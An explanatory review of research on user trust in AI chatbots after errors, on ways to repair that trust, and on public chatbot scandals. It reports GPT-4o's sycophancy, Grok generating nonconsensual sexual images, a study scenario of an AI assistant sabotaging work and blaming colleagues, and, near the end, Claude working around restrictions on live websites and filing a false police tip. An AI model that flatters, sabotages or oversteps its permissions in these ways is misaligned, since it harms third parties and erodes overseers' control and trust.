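*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) measured the loss of trust with a betting game. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with the AI's confidence shown as a percentage. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers. Participants decided whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned whether the answer was right. For one group, the AI's confidence was a reliable guide throughout. For another, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong, although the AI was at least 70% confident in each. The first group bet 7 cents on average and the second bet 5 cents.

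The researchers then varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors in a row | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet on the last 20 questions | Correct decisions on the last 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% |

The drop in trust after a single error was small enough to be due to chance. Five errors lowered trust more than three did, but seven or nine lowered it no more than five.

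The simple model can't explain the lack of recovery. With the values of a and b used above, it predicts that most of the loss will disappear within about ten questions of the last error, because each new answer makes the old ones matter less. Yet people who had seen five confident errors were still betting 1.5 cents less than the control group at least 25 questions later. They seem to have drawn a lasting conclusion about the AI, perhaps that its confidence could mislead them.

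A low bet means that someone wasn't sure whether to believe the AI's answer, since people who thought it was wrong could bet on that instead. By the end, the people who had seen five errors could tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the control group, but they still bet less, so they had become more cautious than they needed to be.

Errors in one subject also reduced trust in the other. When the confident errors were all in maths or all in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the subject with the errors and by 0.53 cents on the other. More than half of the effect carried over, although in theory a failure of competence should mainly reduce trust in the same domain. A user who catches a chatbot inventing a citation may therefore trust its recipes less too, at least for a while.

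### Do failures always count for more?

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) found that people can learn to judge when an overconfident AI is right. Their 200 participants watched moving dots, saw an AI's guess about which colour was the most common, and had to judge whether the guess was right using only the AI's stated confidence. That confidence was too high in one group and too low in the other. After each of the 50 rounds, participants found out whether the guess was right. Those with the overconfident AI judged its guesses correctly 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% of the time in the last ten.

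The researchers explained this with a learning model similar to the one above, also with separate rates for right and wrong answers. People with the overconfident AI adjusted their trust more after its errors, while those with the underconfident AI adjusted more after its right answers. Both groups adjusted most after outcomes that the AI's confidence hadn't led them to expect. Since language models tend to be overconfident, a chatbot's errors probably affect trust more than its right answers. But a consistently underconfident chatbot might gain trust faster than it loses it.

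The consequences of an error also matter. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), people's trust generally rose as they saw that an AI was accurate, but it dropped in the next round if they had trusted the AI and would have done better on their own.

For a University of Strathclyde thesis, *Trust Repair Strategies in Conversational Search*, Omodara (2025) had 52 people do routine banking tasks, such as checking a balance, with a chatbot that made scripted mistakes. Average trust fell from 4.5 to 2.5 out of 5 after factual errors, from 4.8 to 3.5 after ethical ones, and from 4.3 to 4.0 after grammatical ones. Factual errors did the most damage by these figures, but in another comparison in the thesis, trust was a full point lower after ethical errors than after factual ones, so it is unclear from the thesis which of the two does more harm.

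These experiments reveal little about trust over weeks or months. The betting game took about seven minutes and the dot experiment about nine. Dhuliawala's team suggest that longer gaps between uses might soften people's reactions. Ryser and colleagues have called for studies that follow chatbot users through repeated use and software updates. Without such studies, it is hard to know whether someone who catches a chatbot inventing a source will still trust it less a month later.

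### Five ways to repair trust

Suppose a chatbot says that a train leaves at 9:40, and the user misses it because it left at 9:10. When she complains, the chatbot could respond in several ways:

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Apology | I'm sorry, that was my mistake. |
| Explanation | I was using last year's timetable. |
| Denial | The time I gave you was correct. |
| Promise | I'll check the current timetable in future. |
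| Correction | The train leaves at 9:10, and the next one is at 10:10. |

The best-known research on whether to apologise or deny fault is about trust in people. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, asked 200 students to imagine that they were hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter told the applicant that former colleagues had accused her of filing an incorrect tax return. In some versions she was accused of not knowing the tax rules well enough, and in others of doing it on purpose. She then either apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics. The apology generally worked better when the accusation was about competence, and the denial when it was about integrity.

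An apology lowers trust by admitting guilt, but raises it by signaling that the person will do better. People judge ability mainly by successes and integrity mainly by lapses, so an accountant who apologizes for a mistake loses little trust by admitting it, while one who apologizes for fraud loses more trust by admitting it than she regains by showing remorse.

The evidence supports this rule on only some measures. The pattern appeared in ratings of the applicant's integrity, in willingness to hire her and in the responsibilities students would give her. It didn't appear reliably in ratings of her competence or in students' willingness to put themselves at risk by relying on her, which is the measure closest to trust as Mayer and colleagues define it.

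The accusation was also unproven. In a second study, students later saw evidence of whether the applicant was guilty. An apology then worked better than a denial if she was guilty, and worse if she was innocent.

That result is the more useful one for chatbots, because the evidence is usually on the screen. A user who has searched for a citation and found nothing won't believe a chatbot that insists it exists. The denial adds a second falsehood and can make a simple error look like dishonesty. The same goes for denying a biased answer that the user can scroll up and reread. Denial makes sense mainly when the user is wrong. If she says that 7 × 8 is 54, the chatbot should stick to 56, since an apology would admit an error it hadn't made. But language models often apologise or change their position just to satisfy the user, according to earlier research cited in *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi,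 Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026).

Denial has had mixed results in studies of robots. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises experiments in which robots that took the blame regained more trust than robots that denied it, and denial was sometimes worse than no response. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, found that long explanations were best at restoring trust in a delivery robot after a failure, but that denial was best at preventing the loss of trust.

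Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, found silence a poor response to either kind of accusation, because it neither disputes guilt nor shows any intention to improve. Yet most chatbot errors are followed by silence, since a chatbot seldom mentions an error unless the user does.

According to *WSM-Aware HRI*, trust drops more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than when it fails after a simpler attempt to repair trust. Apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective with repeated failures.

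### Do the words work for chatbots?

Omodara's banking chatbot responded to its errors with an apology, simulated compensation or an explanation, depending on the group:

| Response | Trust after the error | Trust after the repair | Rise | How effective people thought it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 2.05 | 3.80 | 1.75 | 4.15 |
| Compensation | 2.03 | 3.44 | 1.41 | 4.56 |
| Explanation | 2.62 | 4.15 | 1.53 | 4.92 |

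Omodara concludes that explanation works best, because that group ended with the highest trust and rated the response it got highest. But the explanation group also had more trust left after the error, and trust rose most in the apology group. The differences in final trust could be due to chance. Ashktorab and colleagues found that the apology people prefer varies with the failure, but Omodara's figures suggest that the response people rate highest isn't necessarily the one that restores the most trust.

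A more serious problem is that the chatbot stopped making mistakes after its repair message, and participants used this faultless version before they filled in the final questionnaire. No group used it without first receiving a message. Participants' trust may have recovered simply because the chatbot now worked.

*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* tested how correcting a chatbot's false claim affects trust in the chatbot. Participants chatted with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew, a web page or an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the claim. All three corrections were about equally effective at changing people's beliefs, but trust in Drew averaged 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.76 after the web page's correction and 4.79 after Dr. Kerry's.

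The paper concludes that self-correction avoids damage to a chatbot's credibility. However, participants didn't rate Drew's trustworthiness before the error, so trust may have fallen in all three groups, only less in the self-correction group. The experiment does show that a chatbot should correct itself rather than leave the correction to others. Without self-correction, its friendliness could even count against it. One participant felt that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie".

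Correcting someone else's error may not earn an AI much trust either. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned their courses with a human adviser who sometimes missed an invalid choice. An AI caught these mistakes, and the final schedule was always right. People still trusted the adviser less after a mistake, but they didn't trust the AI any more for catching it.

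None of these chatbot experiments included a denial, so they can't show whether the rule for accountants holds for chatbots.

### A robot says sorry

Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, measured each step of a repair. Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks in one task and counted bricks in another. In each task the robot succeeded once and showed a happy face, then failed. It then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, started at 65.3 and changed as follows:

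| | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After the success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After the failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| Share of the loss recovered | 44% | 38% |

In the fetching task, trust rose by 11.2 points after the robot succeeded and then fell by 19.5 after it failed. Under the simple model, the success still had the stronger effect, because it closed 32% of the gap to complete trust (11.2 ÷ 34.7), while the failure removed 25% of the trust people had (19.5 ÷ 76.5). On this measure, trust fell by more points than it rose only because there was more of it to lose. The first success may have had an unusually strong effect, though, because until then people had only read about the robot.

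Ratings of the robot's warmth recovered more after the apology than ratings of its competence. Warmth, which covered qualities like friendliness, returned to the high 70s after the fetching task, while competence recovered only to the low 60s. This makes sense, because a sad face is no evidence that the robot will bring the right brick next time. After one failure, 90% of participants were willing to give the robot another chance, but after two only 63% were. There was no group without an apology, so some of the recovery might have happened anyway as the disappointment wore off.

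An apology could be less effective from a chatbot than from this robot. The robot had a face, and its apology was a novelty, whereas regular users may have seen a chatbot apologise many times. The robot's failures were also obvious, while a chatbot's user may wonder how many other errors she has missed, even after it apologises for one. The apology also recovered less trust when the task was counting bricks than when it was fetching them, and counting is closer to a chatbot's work. However, a chatbot can often correct a mistake in the same message, while the robot would have had to make another trip.

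### Restoring trust without fixing the fault

Naderi and colleagues measured trust after the apology but before the robot had done anything better, so people trusted it more without evidence that it had improved. This can harm users, even though a company may see it as success.

An apology can turn accurate trust into overtrust. The user in the earlier example decided, after catching several hallucinations, that 20% of a chatbot's answers were wrong, so she takes two minutes to check an answer whenever a mistake would waste more than 10. Suppose she is right about the 20%, but a graceful apology persuades her that the errors were unusual, and she lowers her estimate to 10%. She now checks only when a mistake would waste more than 20 minutes, so she misses errors she would have caught before, those that would waste 10 to 20 minutes.

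Some of Drew's users made a mistake of this kind. One said the correction showed that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong", and another trusted its statements more because it could correct misinformation. But the researchers had planned both the error and the correction, and Drew had learned nothing. A correction in one conversation normally doesn't change an ordinary chatbot's underlying model either, so the chatbot may make the same error for the next person who asks.

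An apology from a language model isn't good evidence of what it will do next. Ufeoshi and colleagues tested four recent models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. They told two copies of a model how the previous round had ended, let each one apologise, and then asked for its next move. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even when both copies had cooperated. Mistral Large 3 apologised after its partner had exploited it, but went on betraying its partner even when the partner cooperated. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent. When one copy had betrayed the other and offered compensation with its apology, both then cooperated. These were games between AI systems, so they don't show how often a chatbot repeats a factual error after apologising to a user.

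Developers can also improve the wording of an apology without improving the answers. Hill, Owen and Hough (2026), in *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes*, instructed Claude Sonnet 4.6 to identify its error, reassure the user and continue, in a tone suited to the task. They then told the model that its answer didn't seem right, whether or not the answer contained an error. AI judges scored its replies on nine criteria, which didn't include accuracy. With the instructions, its replies earned 76.7% of the available points, compared with 48.9% without them. Such wording is meant to raise users' trust, but no people took part, so the experiment doesn't show that it would.

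Repairing trust helps users when it has fallen too far. In the betting game, the AI returned to its earlier reliability after five confident errors, but people who had seen the errors earned about 4.0 cents per question afterward, compared with 5.2 cents in the control group. They would have gained by trusting its confidence scores again. Someone who avoids a chatbot because of a fault that its maker has since fixed would also gain by trusting it again.

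The most convincing way to repair trust is to show that the system has improved. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* cites robot research in which such demonstrations raised trust above its original level, whereas words alone never fully restored it after repeated failures. This is harder with a chatbot because users can't easily see that it now makes fewer errors. They can repeat the question it got wrong, but a correct answer may show only that the chatbot has improved on that question.

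## What have public chatbot scandals done to trust and use?

Public scandals have led companies to withdraw chatbots, alarmed investors and drawn in regulators, but there is no good evidence that any of them caused a lasting fall in users' trust. Hardly anyone has measured trust before and after a scandal. The best figures on use are for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok gained users while people were using it to undress women in photographs.

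### Five scandals before the Grok images

In March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from conversation, on Twitter. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, trolls soon got it to post racist, sexist and xenophobic slurs, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours. The company said it was "deeply sorry" and would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious users. Nobody seems to have measured how this affected trust in Microsoft, and Tay was shut down before users could decide whether to stop using it.

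*RealHarm* (2025), a review of real failures of chatbots and similar systems, found that about 20% of the incidents that damaged a company's reputation had severe consequences for the company. In these cases, the company often took the system offline, as Microsoft did with Tay. The true share is probably lower, because the review couldn't include failures that nobody reported.

In February 2023, an ad for Google's new chatbot, Bard, gave a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope. *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (Coulter and Bensinger, 2023) reports that Google's parent company lost $100 billion in market value that Wednesday. Google said the mistake highlighted the importance of rigorous testing. Google's presentation that day also disappointed investors, and Microsoft had shown off a rival search engine the day before. IOL's *Google's parent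 company loses more than $100 billion* (2023) points out that Bard was open only to specialist testers, so the fall shows what investors feared for Google's profits but can't show what users felt.

A year later, Google had renamed Bard as Gemini and enabled it to generate images of people. When users asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era, it produced a racially diverse group, and it added non-white people to pictures of America's Founding Fathers. The images led to accusations of bias, even though they resulted from a measure against a different kind of bias. According to MobileSyrup (2024), Google said it had wanted Gemini to show a variety of people but hadn't allowed for requests about a specific group.

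The pictures went viral about three weeks after the feature's launch. Google stopped Gemini drawing people on Thursday 22 February 2024, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. The next day Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the feature had "missed the mark". Alphabet's shares fell by more than 4% the following Monday, but there seems to be no survey of users' trust from before and after. Fortune (2026) reports that Gemini's share of the chatbot app market later grew from 14.7% to 25.2% in a year. The scandal therefore didn't ruin Gemini permanently, but we can't tell from these figures how it affected use in the first few weeks, because they start almost a year later.

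OpenAI's scandal was about flattery. On 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and users were soon sharing examples of ChatGPT praising terrible ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but it released the update because users in a trial had seemed to like it. A company that asks only whether users like a new model can therefore mistake a fault for an improvement. Again, nobody seems to have measured trust before and after the update and published the results.

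On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler on X, Musk's social media platform, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI began deleting the posts the same day. Four days later it apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior" and blamed an update that had led the chatbot to echo users' extremist posts. The effect on xAI's government contracts was mixed. Within a week of the posts, the US Defense Department announced a contract worth up to $200 million. Wired reported that the government's purchasing agency dropped a planned deal with xAI after the posts, but the agency signed one in September.

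### Millions of images and a growing audience

In late December 2025, people began asking Grok's account on X to edit real photographs of women and children to remove their clothes or put them in bikinis and sexual poses. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimates in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) that there were 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

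Musk at first joked that the affair was "way funnier" than other chatbots' trends, according to Futurism. He later said that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, and that if hostile prompts got round this, "we fix the bug immediately". By 15 January, X had announced that its tool would no longer put real people in revealing clothes, but the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that it reportedly still did so that morning in the UK, France and Belgium. The separate Grok chatbot was still making such images in February, according to Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026). A Wired investigation described in Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities still available on Grok's website in June.

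Regulators acted before X announced its restrictions. India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it had done, and Malaysia's communications regulator announced an investigation, according to LexisNexis. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February, and Clubic reports that SpaceX later estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million. That is only about 0.2% of the $250 billion at which the deal valued xAI.

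Meanwhile, Grok was gaining users. The first three rows below use data from the research firm Apptopia, as reported by Kantrowitz (2026), by Reuters and in Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X*. The last comes from another firm, AppMagic, by way of the Wall Street Journal and Social Media Today:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's share of daily US users of chatbot apps | 1.6% (January 2025) | 15.2% (January 2026) |
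| Grok's US market share, as Reuters reports it | 14% (December 2025) | 17.8% (January 2026) |
| US users who stopped using Grok (churn rate) | 45% (second quarter of 2025) | 36% (first quarter of 2026) |
| Monthly downloads of the Grok app | Over 20 million (January 2026) | 8.3 million (April 2026) |

The shares Reuters gives for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok add up to about 100%, so the second row seems to leave out every other competitor. That would explain why its January figure is higher than the first row's.

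Churn fell over a period that includes both the antisemitic posts and the undressed images, so neither scandal drove away enough users to reverse the trend. But churn counts only people who had tried Grok, so it misses anyone who decided never to install it because of the scandals. Grok's app was also new at the start of 2025, and new apps can grow quickly from a small base. Without a comparable chatbot that had no scandal, we can't tell whether Grok would have grown faster without the scandals.

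Downloads fell by nearly 60% between January and April, but this is poor evidence that the images put people off. Downloads peaked when the abuse was at its height and declined after X restricted some functions to paying users. If disgust had caused the decline, we would expect downloads to fall during the scandal and recover after the restrictions.

### What the polls picked up

YouGov surveyed Britons early in the row over the images and found that 13% had a favourable view of Musk and 73% an unfavourable one, much the same as in September. Views of X, at 12% favourable and 65% unfavourable, had also changed little from a year earlier. Opinion was already low, with little room to fall, and the survey took place before some of the worst revelations. It also didn't ask whether people trusted Grok.

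YouGov also runs a daily survey of brands, and in 2026 YouGov published Grok's scores among British adults. A score of −100 would mean that all opinion was negative, and +100 that it was all positive:

| | Grok | Average for AI brands |
|---|---|---|
| General impression | −22.4 | −1.2 |
| Quality, including accuracy | −19.6 | −3.6 |
| Willingness to recommend it | −20.7 | −2.2 |

YouGov takes these scores as a sign that the headlines turned the public against Grok, but acknowledges that Musk's unpopularity may be responsible. Its article doesn't give scores from before the scandals, which could help to separate the two explanations. None of the scores measures trust directly.

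Grok scored low for quality even though its best-known scandals were about hate and sexual abuse and had little to do with factual errors. In theory, doubts about a chatbot's values should spread to other subjects, and that may have happened here. Alternatively, people who dislike Musk may give his products low marks for everything.

Polls about AI companies and their leaders show widespread distrust but don't link it to particular scandals. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five Britons say they aren't fans of the AI giants. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes surveys in Europe and the United States that found distrust of both the technology and the executives who promote it.

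The best evidence on change over time comes from Pew, which found the same level of distrust in American AI companies (59%) in August 2024 and February 2026. Between those surveys, OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, Grok praised Hitler, and most of the outcry over the undressed images occurred. The figures show no large effect on Americans' opinion of AI companies in general, though the scandals may have lowered confidence while something else, such as better products, raised it by the same amount.

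### Who gets the blame

After a scandal, people can blame the chatbot, the company, the users who misused it or AI in general. Google and OpenAI mostly described mistakes in their own design and testing. Microsoft apologised for Tay but also pointed to malicious users. Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who upload it.

The British public seems to expect AI companies to refuse harmful requests, though people may also blame the users who make them. In YouGov's January survey, 96% said AI companies should not be allowed to generate "undressed" images of children, and 87% said the same about adults. More than nine in ten also supported rules that stop chatbots from generating hate speech.

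Experiments on blame are hard to interpret because the results depend on how researchers ask the question. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes research by Joo, who found that people blamed an AI more, and the humans involved less, when the AI seemed human-like. But people blamed the company less only when they had to divide the blame between the parties. When they rated each party separately, they blamed the company just as much whether or not the AI seemed human-like.

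The law creates this problem because a chatbot can't pay damages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), mock jurors divided the fault for harm involving an AI system, then had to reassign the AI's share because it isn't a legal person. In 71 (73%) of the 97 records in which the AI had received some blame, jurors shifted part of that blame to the user or the victim instead of the company that deployed the system.

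That figure overstates jurors' hostility to victims. Suppose a juror assigns 40% of the fault to the AI, 30% to the company, 20% to the user and 10% to the victim. If she removes the AI and keeps the other shares in proportion, the company ends up with 50%, the user with 33% and the victim with 17%. The user and victim have taken on half of the AI's blame, although the juror hasn't changed her mind about either of them. After allowing for this, the researchers found that the company still took less than its proportional share in 26 of 95 records (27%). That is far below 73%, but in those records blaming the AI helped the company and left someone else with more of the blame.

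### How one failure affects other AI systems

If people blame AI in general, one company's scandal can reduce trust in its competitors. The best evidence comes from *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023), which reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people and predictions registered in advance. The experiments were about algorithms that governments use to calculate benefits or detect fraud, not chatbots.

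In one, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly hours of home care dropped from 56 to 32 without explanation. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely it was that another algorithm, or another person, would make mistakes in Kentucky, from 1 to 7. Similar experiments used other benefits and other kinds of participant:

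| Expected likelihood of another mistake | After an algorithm failed | After a person failed |
|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security (representative US sample) | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Benefit fraud (people who worked or trained in technology) | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits, with the usual error rate stated | 5.44 | 4.77 |
| Unemployment benefits, after reading that the algorithms or people had little in common | 4.64 | 4.45 |

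People consistently expected more mistakes from a second algorithm than from a second person, typically by about half a point. They also rated algorithms as more similar to each other than people are, which statistically accounted for most of the difference in the fourth row. Knowing more about AI didn't stop them from generalising. But the gap almost disappeared when they read that the algorithms came from different contractors and had little in common. It disappeared in another experiment, where a person would make the second algorithm's final decisions.

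None of these comparisons included a group that read about no failure, so part of the gap could reflect what people already thought of algorithms. The last row of the table makes this less likely, because a general dislike of algorithms should have persisted even when people were told that algorithms differ from one another.

In one experiment that did measure trust, 200 people read that an algorithm or a person working for a Pennsylvania police department had failed to protect children. They then rated how much they would trust a police department in Rhode Island if it used an algorithm or a person. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.02 for the person. But only 0.36 points of that 1.50-point gap, about a quarter, came from people generalising from the first failure, according to the researchers' analysis. Many people may simply dislike the idea of an algorithm judging whether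 a child is in danger.

Chatbots are brands as well as algorithms, and Longoni's team found that people generalize a failure less from one brand to another than from one algorithm to another. In an experiment, 299 people rated how likely another failure was, and the ratings averaged 5.14 for a second algorithm, 4.46 for a second person and 4.21 for a second brand. Participants mostly thought that people were behind the brand's decisions. This suggests that a scandal will hurt other chatbots more if the public attributes it to AI than if it attributes it to Elon Musk's company. Grok's scores in Britain are far below the average for AI brands, so Britons evidently distinguish between chatbots to some extent.

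Immoral behaviour can also affect people's opinion of other chatbots. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, asked 720 Americans to read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person. In one version it followed normal procedure. In the other it deliberately installed malicious software so that it would have an excuse for falling behind, and its colleagues got the blame for poor work. Participants then rated how likely such assistants in general were to behave immorally, from 1 to 7:

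| | After normal behaviour | After sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants in general | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants in general | 2.67 | 3.49 |

The increase was larger for chatbots, but the difference could be due to chance. In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants judged AIs or humans in general. Ezal's sabotage made people think worse of AIs when Ezal was an AI, but didn't make them think worse of humans when Ezal was human. This is probably because people have met many humans and know that most wouldn't do the same.

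Manoli and colleagues suggest that such reactions could reduce trust in all AI, but they didn't measure trust or follow participants beyond the questionnaire. Real users of ChatGPT also have their own experience of it, which may affect their trust more than a news story about Grok.

### Why people carry on

The simplest explanation for continued use is that most people never encountered the failures. Someone who used Gemini to summarise emails had no reason to ask it for pictures of the Founding Fathers. People who learn about a failure from the news also know that journalists report unusual cases, so they can reasonably think it has little bearing on their own use of chatbots for recipes and spreadsheets. When Grok was used to undress people in images, those harmed were often not its users.

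A lack of alternatives is a less convincing explanation for why people kept using Grok. They could have moved to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, which all have free versions. People do change chatbots, since ChatGPT's share fell from 80.9% to 52.9% in a year, according to figures reported by Reuters. Months of saved conversations may make someone reluctant to leave, but they can't explain why new users arrived during a scandal.

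Grok's availability through X probably explains some of its growth. X puts Grok on its navigation bar and bundles it with some paid subscriptions. Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, told Reuters he suspected this was the biggest reason for Grok's rise. The share of X's US users who also use Grok grew from 2% to 5% over three quarters, according to Apptopia. But the share of Grok's users who also use X fell from 63% to 46%, and less than 1% of sessions on X's app led straight to one on Grok's. Over half of Grok's users therefore seem to have come to it without using X, so its availability there can't explain all of the growth.

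Some people also like an unfiltered product. Kantrowitz notes that Grok's downloads surged as news broke that it would undress people in images on request. Bell (2026), in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, reports that sexual and other adult material accounts for "well over half" of its traffic. The publicity may have attracted people who were only curious, and downloads may later have fallen partly because Grok began charging for some functions. Even so, the timing suggests that some users downloaded Grok because it would make such images.

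Grok can grow even if most of the public disapproves of what it does. In YouGov's survey, only 5% of Britons thought AI companies should be allowed to generate undressed images of adults, but 5% of British adults is more than 2.5 million people. Grok's audience is also unusually male. Men made up 82% of its weekly US users in February 2026, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's.

These users do not necessarily trust Grok. A man who asks it for a picture of his neighbour in a bikini needs hardly any trust in it, because he risks very little if the picture turns out badly. His neighbour bears most of the harm. The man might use Grok this way every night and never ask it about his blood pressure. User numbers are therefore an especially poor measure of trust when a scandal involves harm to other people.

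### Reporting one's own failures

In most of these cases, outsiders found the fault. Reuters spotted Bard's mistake, and users shared what they had seen from Tay, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. In October 2026, Anthropic itself reported failures of its chatbot, Claude, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and work inside the company, Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

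In one case, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so the police might never have learned where it came from if Anthropic hadn't told them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Reporting one's own failures could increase trust by showing integrity. In the experiment with the chatbot Drew, people trusted it more when it corrected its own false claim than when a web page did. But Drew corrected a simple mistake within a conversation, whereas Anthropic reported months of misbehaviour that its customers hadn't seen. Nobody seems to have measured trust in Claude before and after the report, so we don't know whether the report raised or lowered it.

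One drawback of disclosure is that it tells people about failures they would otherwise have missed. For example, one company might have 10 serious incidents in a year, and find and publish them all, while its rival has 30 and publishes none, but journalists discover three. Someone who counts headlines will think the first company is more dangerous. If people also generalise from one AI to another, the first company's report may reduce trust in other companies' chatbots too.
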